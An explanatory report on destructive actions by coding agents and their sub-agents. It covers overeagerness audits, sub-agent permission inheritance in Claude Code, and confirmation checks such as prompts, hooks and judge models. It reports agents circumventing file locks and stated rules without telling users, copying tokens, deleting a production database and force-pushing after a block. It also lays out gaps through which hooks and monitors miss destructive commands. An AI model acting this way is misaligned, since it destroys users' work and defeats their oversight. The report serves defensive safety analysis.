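Few people outside the AI companies can run the resampling test, because it needs private sessions in which something went wrong. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start instead from ordinary public sessions. They study overeagerness, by which they mean surprising and sometimes reckless actions that an agent takes to achieve the user's goal, but that go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. They cite OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had asked only to keep the job alive.

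The sessions come from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. Lim and Neo kept English-language Claude Code sessions in which the agent had written all the code and nobody had labelled any misbehaviour. From these they drew 100 sessions, with no more than four from any one repository. An audit then has four steps:

1. The researchers write a scenario, such as a file that the model needs to edit but finds locked.
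2. A language model reads the session and picks a natural place to cut it.
3. An auditor model continues from the cut. It writes the user's messages and the results of commands, while the model under test acts as the coding agent. They have at most three exchanges.
4. Judge models read the whole transcript but score only what happened after the cut. One judge checks for the specific behaviour in the scenario, and another rates overeagerness in general from 1 to 10.

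Lim and Neo tested Kimi K3 from Moonshot, GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI and DeepSeek V4 Pro across three scenarios and 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits. They later repeated the locked-file scenario with an explicit rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, delivered as a `CLAUDE.md` instruction would be.

| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Range across models, per 100 audits | Highest rate |
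|---|---|---|---|
| The user's login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Creating, editing or deleting files | 6–31 | Kimi K3 |
| A file needed for the task is read-only | Unlocking the file or getting around the lock | 87–94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| The same, with an explicit rule | The same | 0–13 | Kimi K3 |

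The scenario affected behaviour far more than the model did, so a single "overeagerness rate" for a model would mean little. Most of the behaviour was mild. Each model's average general score was between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten audits received the minimum score of 1.

The login results don't reliably rank the models because the counts are small. With 100 audits, a count of 1 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent, and a count of 6 with a rate of about 3 to 12 per cent. The difference is clearer in the questions scenario, with 31 cases for Kimi K3 and 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

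The locked-file result matters most for data loss, because people sometimes make a file read-only to protect it. Without a written rule, the lock gave very little protection. One DeepSeek run copied the file's contents into a new file with different ownership and deleted the original. In another run, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the lock as deliberate, removed it, and never restored it or told the user. Any sub-agent that worked on the project afterwards would have found the file unprotected.

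However, a read-only setting can also be a mistake that someone wants fixed, so Lim and Neo added the rule. It stopped the behaviour in all 100 audits for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Kimi K3 continued in 13 audits. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and wrote, "I need to work around it." An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent would also receive such a rule, but the model might not follow it.

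### How far to trust the audits

The audits seem realistic. Lim and Neo had a judge compare transcripts with real sessions and choose the more realistic one. It chose the continued sessions 42 per cent of the time and the original sessions they came from 43 per cent, though this comparison used only ten sessions. It chose scenarios that an auditor had invented from scratch 29 per cent of the time. Across all 900 audits, the tested model expressed some suspicion of a test five times and never stated outright that it was in one.

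A person also judged 30 of the cases without first seeing the judges' verdicts. The person agreed with the judges in every login and locked-file case they could decide, but in only seven of the ten cases from the questions scenario. In the other three, the model had edited only comments or documentation, which the person hadn't counted. Lim and Neo kept these cases because their definition covers any file. The 31 cases for Kimi K3 therefore probably include some harmless edits.

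Some of the rates may be too low because, in several login audits, the model never ran a command that would have shown it the colleague's details, so it had no chance to misuse them. The setup also differs from normal use. Every session started with a Claude model, but none of the tested models was Claude, and the auditor imitated the Claude Code harness instead of running it. The auditor and all the judges were DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is related to one of the tested models and could have affected that model's scores.

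### From a measured rate to lost files

The chance that a run permanently destroys data can be written as a product:

P(permanent loss) = P(risky situation) × P(destructive action | risky situation) × P(no recovery | destructive action)

Suppose 5 per cent of runs reach a risky situation, the agent acts destructively in 2 per cent of those, and half of these actions destroy something nobody can restore. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.05 per cent per run. The simulated production test and the resampling tests mainly estimate the second factor, how often an agent in a risky situation acts destructively. The other two depend on the user's project, including how many agents share it and how much work is committed.

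Even the middle factor covers mostly bad decisions, such as deleting something without permission, but many of the losses in the earlier cases were accidents. Guillemot's agent was trying to delete a scratch folder, and Claude Code was trying to remove an old mirror. A model that simulates command results might miss such accidents, because it would have to detect that a variable has changed or that a folder is really a junction. Running the commands on a disposable computer would reproduce these bugs more reliably.

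A judge given only one agent's transcript can also miss damage to another agent's work. In rulestack's case, the parent's transcript would have shown a standard command for finishing a rebase. To detect the damage, the judge would also have needed evidence that a sub-agent was adding drafts to the same files.

Tests can also miss behaviour that appears in long sessions. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents of reckless or otherwise unwanted behaviour during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all from earlier versions. A 24-hour round of testing before internal release had missed the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic explains that automated testers struggle to imitate very long sessions, and that rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of runs. A model may also behave better if it suspects it is being tested. An analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested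 that it privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

### No test compares delegated and undelegated work

These tests can't show whether a sub-agent is more likely to delete the wrong file than a main agent doing the same job. Some of the internal Claude Code sessions may have included sub-agents, but Anthropic doesn't report separate rates for them, and Lim and Neo test one agent at a time.

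Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes explained trivial things to its sub-agents at length while leaving out context they needed. They also saw it catch and correct wrong results from sub-agents. In one monitored case with Mythos 5, Anthropic accidentally started several agents in the same folder to solve maths problems. Many of the agents killed each other's processes and tried to protect their own. Sharing a workspace can lead to destructive behaviour that a test with one agent would miss, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

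A direct test could start each task from the same session and compare the main agent doing the work itself with the main agent writing a brief for a fresh sub-agent that has the same model, tools and permissions. A third condition with a fork would help separate the effect of missing context from the effect of delegation.

A test of whether delegation makes destructive actions more common would need about 2,300 runs of ordinary tasks in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 1 to 2 per cent. About 290 would be enough if the runs started from risky moments, where the rate might rise from 20 to 30 per cent. But that test would miss any effect delegation has on how often risky moments arise.

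### How rare mistakes add up

The earlier formula for 20 independent sub-agents also applies to repeated runs. If each of *n* independent runs has a chance *p* of a destructive mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Assuming *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance over 50 runs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent.

| Chance per run | 10 runs | 50 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
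| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 13.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | Over 99.9% |

A user who starts 50 sub-agents a day reaches 1,000 runs in 20 working days, so a mistake that is rare in each run can become likely within a month. Low rates are also hard to verify, because a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one in each run is below 0.1 per cent.

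Sub-agents' mistakes probably cluster, especially if they all work from the same brief. Suppose one brief in 20 is misleading, each sub-agent that receives it has a 2 per cent chance of a mistake, and the others make none. The average is still 0.1 per cent per run. But the chance of at least one mistake in a batch of 50 sharing a brief is about 3.2 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent if mistakes were independent, and a batch that goes wrong contains about 1.6 mistakes on average, instead of barely more than one. In the extreme case, where one brief in 1,000 causes all 50 sub-agents to make the mistake, only 0.1 per cent of batches would go wrong, but each would contain 50 mistakes.

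The expected number of mistakes per batch is 0.05 in each of these examples. The chance of at least one mistake cannot exceed 50 × 0.1 per cent, or 5 per cent, however the mistakes are related. The 4.9 per cent figure for independent mistakes is therefore close to the maximum, but it does not measure how large the damage will be.

Clustering matters less over a longer period if each batch has a new brief. With the misleading briefs in the example above, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 daily batches is about 48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if all 1,000 runs were independent. But some hazards persist from day to day, such as a wrong line in `CLAUDE.md` or a test folder with junctions to live files. The daily batches are then not independent either, and a month without a mistake may only mean that no sub-agent has yet had a reason to delete that folder.

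## What permissions a sub-agent inherits

A sub-agent that misunderstands its task can delete only what its permissions let it reach. In Claude Code, an ordinary sub-agent starts with nearly all of the main agent's permissions. A user can narrow them, but some settings that look restrictive have no effect in many sessions.

### Tools, rules and modes in Claude Code

The tools a sub-agent inherits include those of any connected MCP servers, which link an agent to outside services such as GitHub. Anthropic gives background sub-agents fewer built-in tools, but these still include the shell, `Edit` and `Write`, so the difference does little to protect files. A sub-agent's definition, a text file with settings at the top and instructions below, can limit the sub-agent's tools with `tools`, an allowlist, or `disallowedTools`, a denylist.

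Permission rules in the user's settings allow or deny particular calls. For example, a deny rule for `Bash(git push *)` stops Claude Code's shell tool, Bash, from running commands that begin with `git push`. Such a rule applies to the main agent and to every sub-agent. The harness enforces it, but does not enforce instructions in `CLAUDE.md`.

The permission mode applies to tool calls that no rule covers. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Manual mode asks the user before most edits and commands, while in auto mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. The `acceptEdits` mode lets an agent edit files in the working folder, and delete them with `rm`, without asking. Plan mode is for research and blocks edits. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips nearly all checks, though deny rules still apply.

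A definition can request its own mode with the `permissionMode` field, but the main conversation's mode decides whether the request counts:

| Main conversation's mode | Mode the sub-agent runs in |
|---|---|
| Manual, or `dontAsk` (which denies a call instead of asking) | The one in its definition, with a few exceptions such as `bypassPermissions` |
| Plan | Plan |
| `acceptEdits`, auto or `bypassPermissions` | The main conversation's mode, whatever the definition requests |

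Anthropic warns developers about the last row. That row has mattered more since version 2.1.283, which made auto mode the default for new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. As a result, `permissionMode` does nothing in a session with default settings.

The `permissionMode` field can also give a sub-agent looser permissions than the main session. If the user works in Manual mode and a definition requests `acceptEdits`, the sub-agent can delete project files without asking, where the main agent would have to ask. Teams often keep definitions in the shared repository, so the user may not have written that line. Anthropic ignores `permissionMode` in definitions that come with plugins, for security reasons.

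Permissions can also spread from a sub-agent to the main agent. When a user grants a background sub-agent's permission request for the rest of the session, the grant applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

### A read-only reviewer that can write

Suppose a user defines this reviewer and starts it from a session in auto mode:

```
---
name: reviewer
description: Reviews code without changing it
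tools: Read, Grep, Glob, Bash
permissionMode: plan
memory: project
---
Review the latest changes. Do not modify any files.
```

The definition looks read-only, but the reviewer can write:

- `tools` leaves out `Edit` and `Write` but includes `Bash`, so the reviewer can still run `rm`, `sed -i` or `git reset --hard`. Anthropic's own example of a code reviewer has the same gap, and the documentation says so.
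- `permissionMode: plan` has no effect, because the main conversation is in auto mode.
- `memory: project` gives the reviewer a folder for notes that it keeps between sessions. Claude Code automatically enables `Read`, `Write` and `Edit` so that it can maintain them, which brings back the two tools missing from the list. The documentation mentions no restriction to the notes folder.
- The last line is an instruction, which the model may not follow.

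How well the user's files are protected depends on the session's mode. In auto mode, the classifier still evaluates the reviewer's commands. In `acceptEdits` mode, the reviewer could delete a project file with `rm` without asking anyone, although this mode doesn't automatically approve `git reset --hard`. In Manual mode, the reviewer would actually run in plan mode, where the classifier or the user must approve any deletion from the shell.

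A shorter definition is safer:

```
---
name: reviewer
description: Reviews code without changing it
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
---
Review the latest changes. Do not modify any files.
```

This reviewer can read and search files but has no tool that changes them, whatever mode the session is in. It also lacks the `Agent` tool, so it can't start another sub-agent that has such tools. Adding `Agent(Explore)` to permit only the built-in search agent wouldn't be safe, because in a sub-agent's definition Claude Code ignores the type in parentheses and would let the reviewer start other types too. A project can also define its own sub-agent named Explore, which replaces the built-in one.

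An allowlist protects better than `disallowedTools: Write, Edit`, which leaves the shell and all the MCP tools available. The allowlist field must be named `tools`, because Claude Code silently ignores fields it doesn't recognise. If a user instead writes `allowedTools`, an option in Anthropic's developer kit, the sub-agent inherits every tool. Users can test the restriction by asking the reviewer sub-agent to create a file in a throwaway repository, once in each mode they work in.

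Without a shell, the reviewer can't run `git diff` to see the latest changes, but the main agent can save the diff to a file for it to read. If the reviewer has to run commands itself, its definition can include a hook that checks each one. In Anthropic's example, a database sub-agent keeps the shell, but a script blocks any command that contains an SQL write operation.

On macOS and Linux, such a hook blocks nothing unless its script is executable. If the sub-agent is defined in a project, Claude Code runs it without its hooks until the user marks the folder as trusted. The user should therefore test the hook with a command it is meant to block.

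### Inheritance and attenuation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend attenuation, which means narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates. Let P be the set of actions the parent may take, T the set the task needs, and C the set the child may take. Then:

Plain inheritance: C = P

Attenuation: C = P ∩ T

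The intersection P ∩ T contains only the actions that the parent is allowed to take and the child's task needs. Further delegation can reduce these permissions but never expand them. If the child delegates part of its work, the next sub-agent gets P ∩ T₁ ∩ T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the actions needed for the first and second tasks.

Suppose the main agent asks a sub-agent to update a project's tests for a new date format:

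| Action | Parent may do it (P) | Task needs it (T) | Child under inheritance | Child under attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `src/` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit `src/` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read and edit `tests/` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete files in `exports/` | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Push to the remote | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Install a package | No | Yes | No | No |

Inheritance gives the sub-agent three permissions it doesn't need, and two of them could destroy work outside the task. The last row shows a request that neither approach can satisfy, so the sub-agent has to report that it needs the package, and the user can decide whether to install it.

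Attenuation doesn't protect files that the task involves changing. P's sub-agent had to clean up a workspace, which included deleting files there. A path limit would have protected the expense records only if someone had thought to exclude them. But in Guillemot's case, the test only needed to delete a scratch folder in `/tmp`, so an enforced limit to that folder would have saved the home directory.

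In Claude Code, a sub-agent mostly gets only the tools that are both listed in its `tools` field and available by inheritance. The field grants whole tools, so limiting edits to `tests/` would need a hook that checks each path. A specifier in `disallowedTools` doesn't help, because `Bash(git push *)` removes the entire shell. A definition can also give a sub-agent access that its parent lacks, since its `mcpServers` field can connect the sub-agent to services that the main conversation can't use.

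### How other harnesses limit sub-agents

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, five of which let one agent explicitly start another. The study excludes Claude Code and Cursor because their source code isn't public. It describes each program at a fixed version from around early 2026, so details may have changed.

| Harness | How an agent delegates | Limits Rombaut describes for sub-agents | Protection in the harness generally |
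|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The model chooses a role: build, plan, explore or general | Tool permissions for each role | Approval prompts, no operating-system sandbox |
| Codex CLI | The model starts, messages and closes sub-agents through separate tools | A maximum depth | An operating-system sandbox, and a second model that scores the risk of tool calls |
| OpenHands | The parent's controller creates a child controller | None | A Docker container, which separates commands from the user's own files |
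| Cline | The model uses the tools `new_task` or `use_subagents` | None | Approval settings for each tool and scope, and a filter for dangerous shell operators |
| Gemini CLI | The harness runs a separate loop for the sub-agent | A turn limit and a deadline | Approval rules for each tool, no sandbox |

OpenCode comes closest to attenuation, because the harness enforces different permissions for each role. But like the reviewer above, its plan and explore roles keep the shell, even though the plan role can't use the editing tools on most paths and the explore role can't use them by default. Since OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox, a command that gets past its approval prompts can delete anything the user can. A Docker container or Codex's sandbox limits the damage by restricting what commands can reach, whichever agent runs them.

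The search agent in AutoCodeRover, another of the 13, is truly read-only because all eight of its tools only search code. A separate agent then writes the patch as text without calling any tools, so neither agent has a shell. This is practical because AutoCodeRover always goes through the same stages, so its developers could decide in advance what each one needs. A main agent in Claude Code or OpenCode creates subtasks as it works, so nobody knows T exactly beforehand.

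### Checking authority at each action

A sub-agent that lacks permission to delete data can still cause a deletion by asking an agent that has it, if that agent treats the request as legitimate. Reid and colleagues call this a confused deputy failure. The problem isn't specific to AI, but they consider language models particularly susceptible because training generally doesn't teach the models to question the authority behind an instruction.

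For example, the read-only reviewer might report that the `legacy/` folder is unused and recommend removing it. The main agent, which has permission to delete files, then deletes it. Every permission check has worked as designed, although the user only asked for a review. Requests can also go from parent to child, as when Mythos 5's sub-agent cited its supervisor's instruction as approval to edit a running job. An agent can also start a sub-agent with permissions it lacks itself and have the sub-agent take the action.

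Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action instead of once at the start of a task. Before a deletion, the check must confirm that the agent may delete files in that folder and that the user has approved the deletion. A request from another agent isn't proof of that. The check matters most after a hand-off, a delay, a retry or a change of context. If the user approves deleting `legacy/` at ten and withdraws the approval five minutes later, a sub-agent that checked only at ten will still delete the folder. In long delegation chains, withdrawing a permission should interrupt the agents that rely on it.

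Claude Code checks each tool call in several steps, and the permission mode is only one of them. A message from another agent also doesn't count as the user's answer to a pending permission prompt. But a permission rule determines whether the session allows a call, not whether the sub-agent's task requires it. Auto mode comes closer to checking the latter, because its classifier should block actions that go beyond the user's request. The classifier also reviews a sub-agent's work and final report before the main agent receives them. That review can keep a bad recommendation from reaching the main agent, but it happens too late to stop the sub-agent itself from deleting data.

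### When the parent stops

A user who notices that files are disappearing will probably stop the agent they are talking to. If its sub-agents keep running, they may continue deleting files unsupervised. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend recursive shutdown, in which stopping a parent also stops its sub-agents. They suggest time limits and caps on the number of sub-agents in case the shutdown signal fails. A one-hour limit would end a forgotten sub-agent, but it wouldn't stop an `rm -rf` that takes seconds.

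In an interactive Claude Code session, a sub-agent that has started background sub-agents waits for their results before it finishes, so they normally finish first. In scripted runs, a background sub-agent can keep running after the one that started it has finished, and it then reports to the main conversation. Anthropic's page on sub-agents doesn't specify what happens to running sub-agents when the user interrupts the main conversation. The safest response to a mistaken deletion is to open the task list with `/tasks` and stop each sub-agent there. Pressing Esc at a sub-agent's permission prompt denies only that call, and the sub-agent continues.

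Stopping the model may not be enough, because a background sub-agent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends. A complete shutdown also has to end those processes and prevent a restart. Claude can resume a sub-agent it stopped by sending it a message, but Claude Code initially refuses such a message if the user stopped the sub-agent.

An abrupt stop can leave a rebase half finished or a lock in place, and the parent may not have information about how far the work got. Gemini CLI gives a sub-agent that reaches its deadline one final turn to produce output. A harness could do the same after an emergency stop, with all tools switched off, so that the sub-agent can describe what it has done without taking further action.

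### What narrow permissions cost

The main drawback of narrow permissions is that they can block work. A sub-agent that may edit only `tests/` might discover that the fault is in `src/`. It then has to stop and report back, and the parent has to fix the fault itself or start another sub-agent with wider permissions. Codex CLI has a tool that lets the model request more access during a session, so an agent can start with little access and get more without a restart. This protects the user only if someone reviews each request carefully.

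If agents get stuck too often, users may switch the whole session to a more permissive mode. In Claude Code, this also overrides any stricter mode set in the sub-agents' definitions. Slightly too loose restrictions that users leave on may therefore prevent more damage than exact ones they turn off.

Writing a separate definition for every task would also take too much effort. A few reusable roles are more realistic, such as one that searches, one that edits and one that runs tests. Each role allows somewhat more than a given task needs, but far less than full inheritance. A deny rule takes even less effort, because one rule covers all agents in a session. An organisation can put such rules in its managed policy, which according to Soldani is the only layer of control a user can't unset.

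The shell is the hardest tool to restrict. One of the agents Rombaut examined, mini-swe-agent, reads, searches, edits and runs code using only the shell. A rule against `rm` still allows `find -delete`, `git clean -f` and a one-line Python program that deletes files. An allowlist of seemingly harmless commands has gaps too, since `git diff --output=app.py` overwrites `app.py` with the diff. Permission to run tests also allows any deletion in the test code, as in Guillemot's case. Limits on a sub-agent that needs a shell are therefore reliable only if it also runs in a sandbox.

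### The PocketOS deletion and the scope of a token

Limits on files and commands don't help much if an agent can use a token, a kind of password for programs, that gives it power over another system. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry describes the agent as working on a staging environment, a version of a system used for testing. A single call to the hosting company Railway deleted both the production database and the backups stored on the same volume (a unit of disk storage). Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the deletion took nine seconds.

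As far as anyone has reported, the incident involved a single agent and no sub-agents, so it isn't evidence that delegation makes deletions more likely. It does show how much one agent can destroy with a token whose scope is too broad.

Abdelwahab describes Railway's forms of access on the company's blog. An account token covers everything in a user's account, across all workspaces. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or a single environment within it. Outside applications can also act for a user with the specific permissions that user has granted. The agent at PocketOS used an account token, the broadest of these.

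In the notation above, P included everything in the account, while T was limited to the staging environment. If the agent's token had covered only staging, Railway should have refused to delete the production database, whatever the agent's reasons for trying. Instructions had not prevented the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had violated. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the list suggests that the agent had rules against what it did.

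Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* adds that Railway had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions made by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to programs. Crane blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards, while Railway emphasises the token's scope. Each company has a stake in who gets blamed, but they agree on what happened, so this case is better confirmed than most of the others.

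Delegation would make a broad Railway token more dangerous. If the token is in a project folder, every sub-agent with a shell there can read it, even one that is only supposed to tidy the tests. Claude Code's `tools` field can't reduce what the token permits, because Railway enforces the token's scope. The user has to create a narrower token for the task and keep broader ones where the agents can't access them.

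Reid and colleagues also recommend a separate identity for each running agent, and advise against letting agents use shared credentials or those of the person they work for. If 20 sub-agents share one token, the hosting company's log can show that someone used it to delete a database, but not which sub-agent did.

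## Confirmation before destructive commands

Even narrow permissions leave a sub-agent some files it may delete, and it can pick the wrong ones. A check on each command before it runs is then the last chance to prevent the loss. Coding agents use four kinds of check, which differ in who decides and in how much of the user's request they have to go on:

| Check | Who decides on a background sub-agent's command | What they have of the original request |
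|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | The user | Their own memory of it, but little of the sub-agent's work |
| Approval of a plan | The user, usually before the sub-agent starts | Their own memory of it and the main agent's plan, but not the later brief |
| A fixed rule or hook | A program | Normally nothing, only the proposed command |
| A judging model | A second model | In Claude Code, the delegation brief instead of the user's messages |

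One command may go through several of these checks. Claude Code applies deny rules and rules that require a prompt before the judging model evaluates the command. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves `rm` on a critical path (a location that is especially dangerous to delete), even if a hook allows it.

### Prompts and approval fatigue

The user knows the request better than any program does, but sees little of what a background sub-agent is doing. In the constructed disk-space example, a confirmation prompt would show `find build exports -type f -mtime +30 -delete` without listing the files it matches. The user, who is probably busy with something else, would have to remember that the corrected March exports are in `exports/` and more than 30 days old.

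Confirmation prompts sometimes disappear or omit the command. In *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears*, a Cursor user reports that a sub-agent's prompt can vanish when the user switches between threads, leaving the sub-agent waiting indefinitely. *Sub-agent approval buttons shown in 3 places*, another Cursor bug report, describes approval buttons that sometimes appear without the command. The second bug is riskier because users may approve a command they can't read, whereas a lost prompt only delays the work.

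Claude Code may once have run background sub-agents without confirmation prompts. *Agents*, a third-party guide by dak-dev, describes sub-agents that got their permissions before launch and had every other request denied automatically. This spares the user interruptions, but the user has to predict what the sub-agent will need.

Users approve nearly all the confirmation prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because most proposed commands are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9 per cent.

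An experiment in the second article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the judging model in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

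The testers worked in a test environment, where a deletion would not have harmed them, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because they stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

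Sub-agents can make users tire of permission prompts sooner. If 20 sub-agents each asked for permission ten times an hour, the user would have to answer 50 prompts in 15 minutes. Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, and that 62 per cent of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

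Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if someone notices the problem in time, and Anthropic expects it to be much less effective with several agents.

Even a single confirmation prompt can be too long to review properly. *The blast radius principle* (2026) observes that a person approving a long clean-up list reads the first lines carefully and skims the rest. A shorter list of only the files that Git can't restore would probably get more attention.

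### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude presents its intended steps and waits for the user to edit or approve them before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Users evidently read plans more closely, although many rejections are probably about the approach rather than safety.

Delegation weakens this check because the main agent writes its briefs after the user has approved the plan. In the disk-space example, the plan included the exception for the March exports but the brief left it out, so the user's approval wouldn't have saved the exports.

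The sub-agent normally can't submit its own plan, because Anthropic withholds the necessary tool unless the sub-agent's definition sets plan mode. A user who wants to check what a sub-agent will be told can ask the main agent to include the exact brief in its plan.

A plan also offers little protection if the agent approves it itself. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, has a `plan` command that lists changes and an `apply` command that makes them. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* reports that Claude Code used Terraform to delete the database of DataTalksClub's course platform, which held 2.5 years of submissions, and its automatic backups.

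The founder, Alexey Grigorev, said he had let the agent handle planning, applying and destroying, which "removed the last safety layer". He restored the database with help from Amazon's cloud service and now reviews every plan and runs destructive actions himself. The article doesn't mention sub-agents, but a main agent that approves its sub-agents' plans removes the same safety layer.

### Fixed rules and hooks

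Fatigue doesn't affect a fixed rule, which applies in the same way whichever agent proposes a command. A simple hook compares only the text of the command with a list of forbidden patterns, so omissions from the brief don't affect the result.

yurukusa (2026), in *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, counts three reports on Claude Code's tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026 in which Git commands destroyed a user's uncommitted work. The reporters were unrelated and used different versions on Windows and macOS, so a single faulty release is an unlikely explanation.

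yurukusa publishes a package of hooks against such losses. The guide *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters* gives some typical cases. Claude runs `git reset --hard HEAD` to start afresh, `git reset --hard origin/main` to get out of a merge conflict, or `git reset --hard && git clean -fd` when it hits a problem overnight. A hook that blocks any command containing `git reset --hard` or `git clean -f` would stop all of these.

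Such a hook would therefore have prevented the three reported losses if the agents had typed these commands directly. It would have missed `git checkout -f main`, which isn't on the list, and `git -C app reset --hard`, where a folder name separates `git` from `reset`. It would also have missed a script that ran the reset.

yurukusa is right that a hook is stronger than a rule in `CLAUDE.md`, but claims too much in writing that a model can't bypass hooks. Another guide, *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, includes a pattern that blocks a recursive `rm` if the path right after the options starts with `/`, `~`, `$HOME` or `..`. It gives mixed results on commands like those in the earlier cases:

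| Command | Does the pattern block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~/` | Yes | The path starts with `~` |
| `rm -rf /tmp/test-1` | Yes, a false alarm | Every absolute path starts with `/` |
| `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | No | The home directory isn't the first path |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | No | A quotation mark comes before `$HOME` |
| `find build exports -type f -mtime +30 -delete` | No | The command doesn't use `rm` |
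| `./run-tests` | No | Any deletion is inside the script |

The third command deleted most of the files on a user's Mac in December 2025. Other hooks in yurukusa's package may catch some of what this pattern misses, but each additional pattern can also cause false alarms like the one in the second row.

In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, one participant calls variations in quoting "the genuinely hard part" and offers a different kind of hook. The hook saves a copy of the target before a destructive command runs, and blocks only commands it can't undo, such as a force push. A false match then mostly just uses some disk space instead of causing an interruption.

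An agent may also look for a way around a block. Karakun (2026) describes a push that Git rejected because Claude hadn't confirmed the state of the remote. Claude immediately retried with `--force`. The forced push replaced only Claude's own earlier commit, so it did no harm.

Karakun recommends branch protection, a rule on the remote that rejects pushes to the main branch from any machine. The remote enforces the rule, so a sub-agent can't get around it by wording the command differently.

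### A model as the judge

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code with decisions by a judging model. According to Anthropic, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision, and the results so that instructions planted in a file can't reach the model.

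Inside a sub-agent, the brief takes the place of the user's messages, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the judging model check the delegation too. That check is the best chance to save the March exports, because the judge then has both the user's instruction to keep them and a brief that doesn't mention them. If the judge allows the delegation, it has much less reason to block the sub-agent's `find` command, which follows the brief exactly.

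The judging model works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent in 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

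In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a request to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise a force push. A delegation brief could make this mistake more likely, because the main agent may state its guess about what the user wants as a plain instruction.

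When the judge blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The sessions weren't a random sample, and people who choose manual approval may work on different tasks, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

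The judge doesn't check edits that an agent makes to project files with its editing tools, because the user can review them through version control. That reasoning fails if the agent overwrites uncommitted edits. The judge does receive the current Git status before commands such as `git reset --hard`, so it can distinguish a harmless reset from one that discards uncommitted work. The status would have shown rulestack's drafts as changes to a tracked file, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the check also covers `git rebase --skip`.

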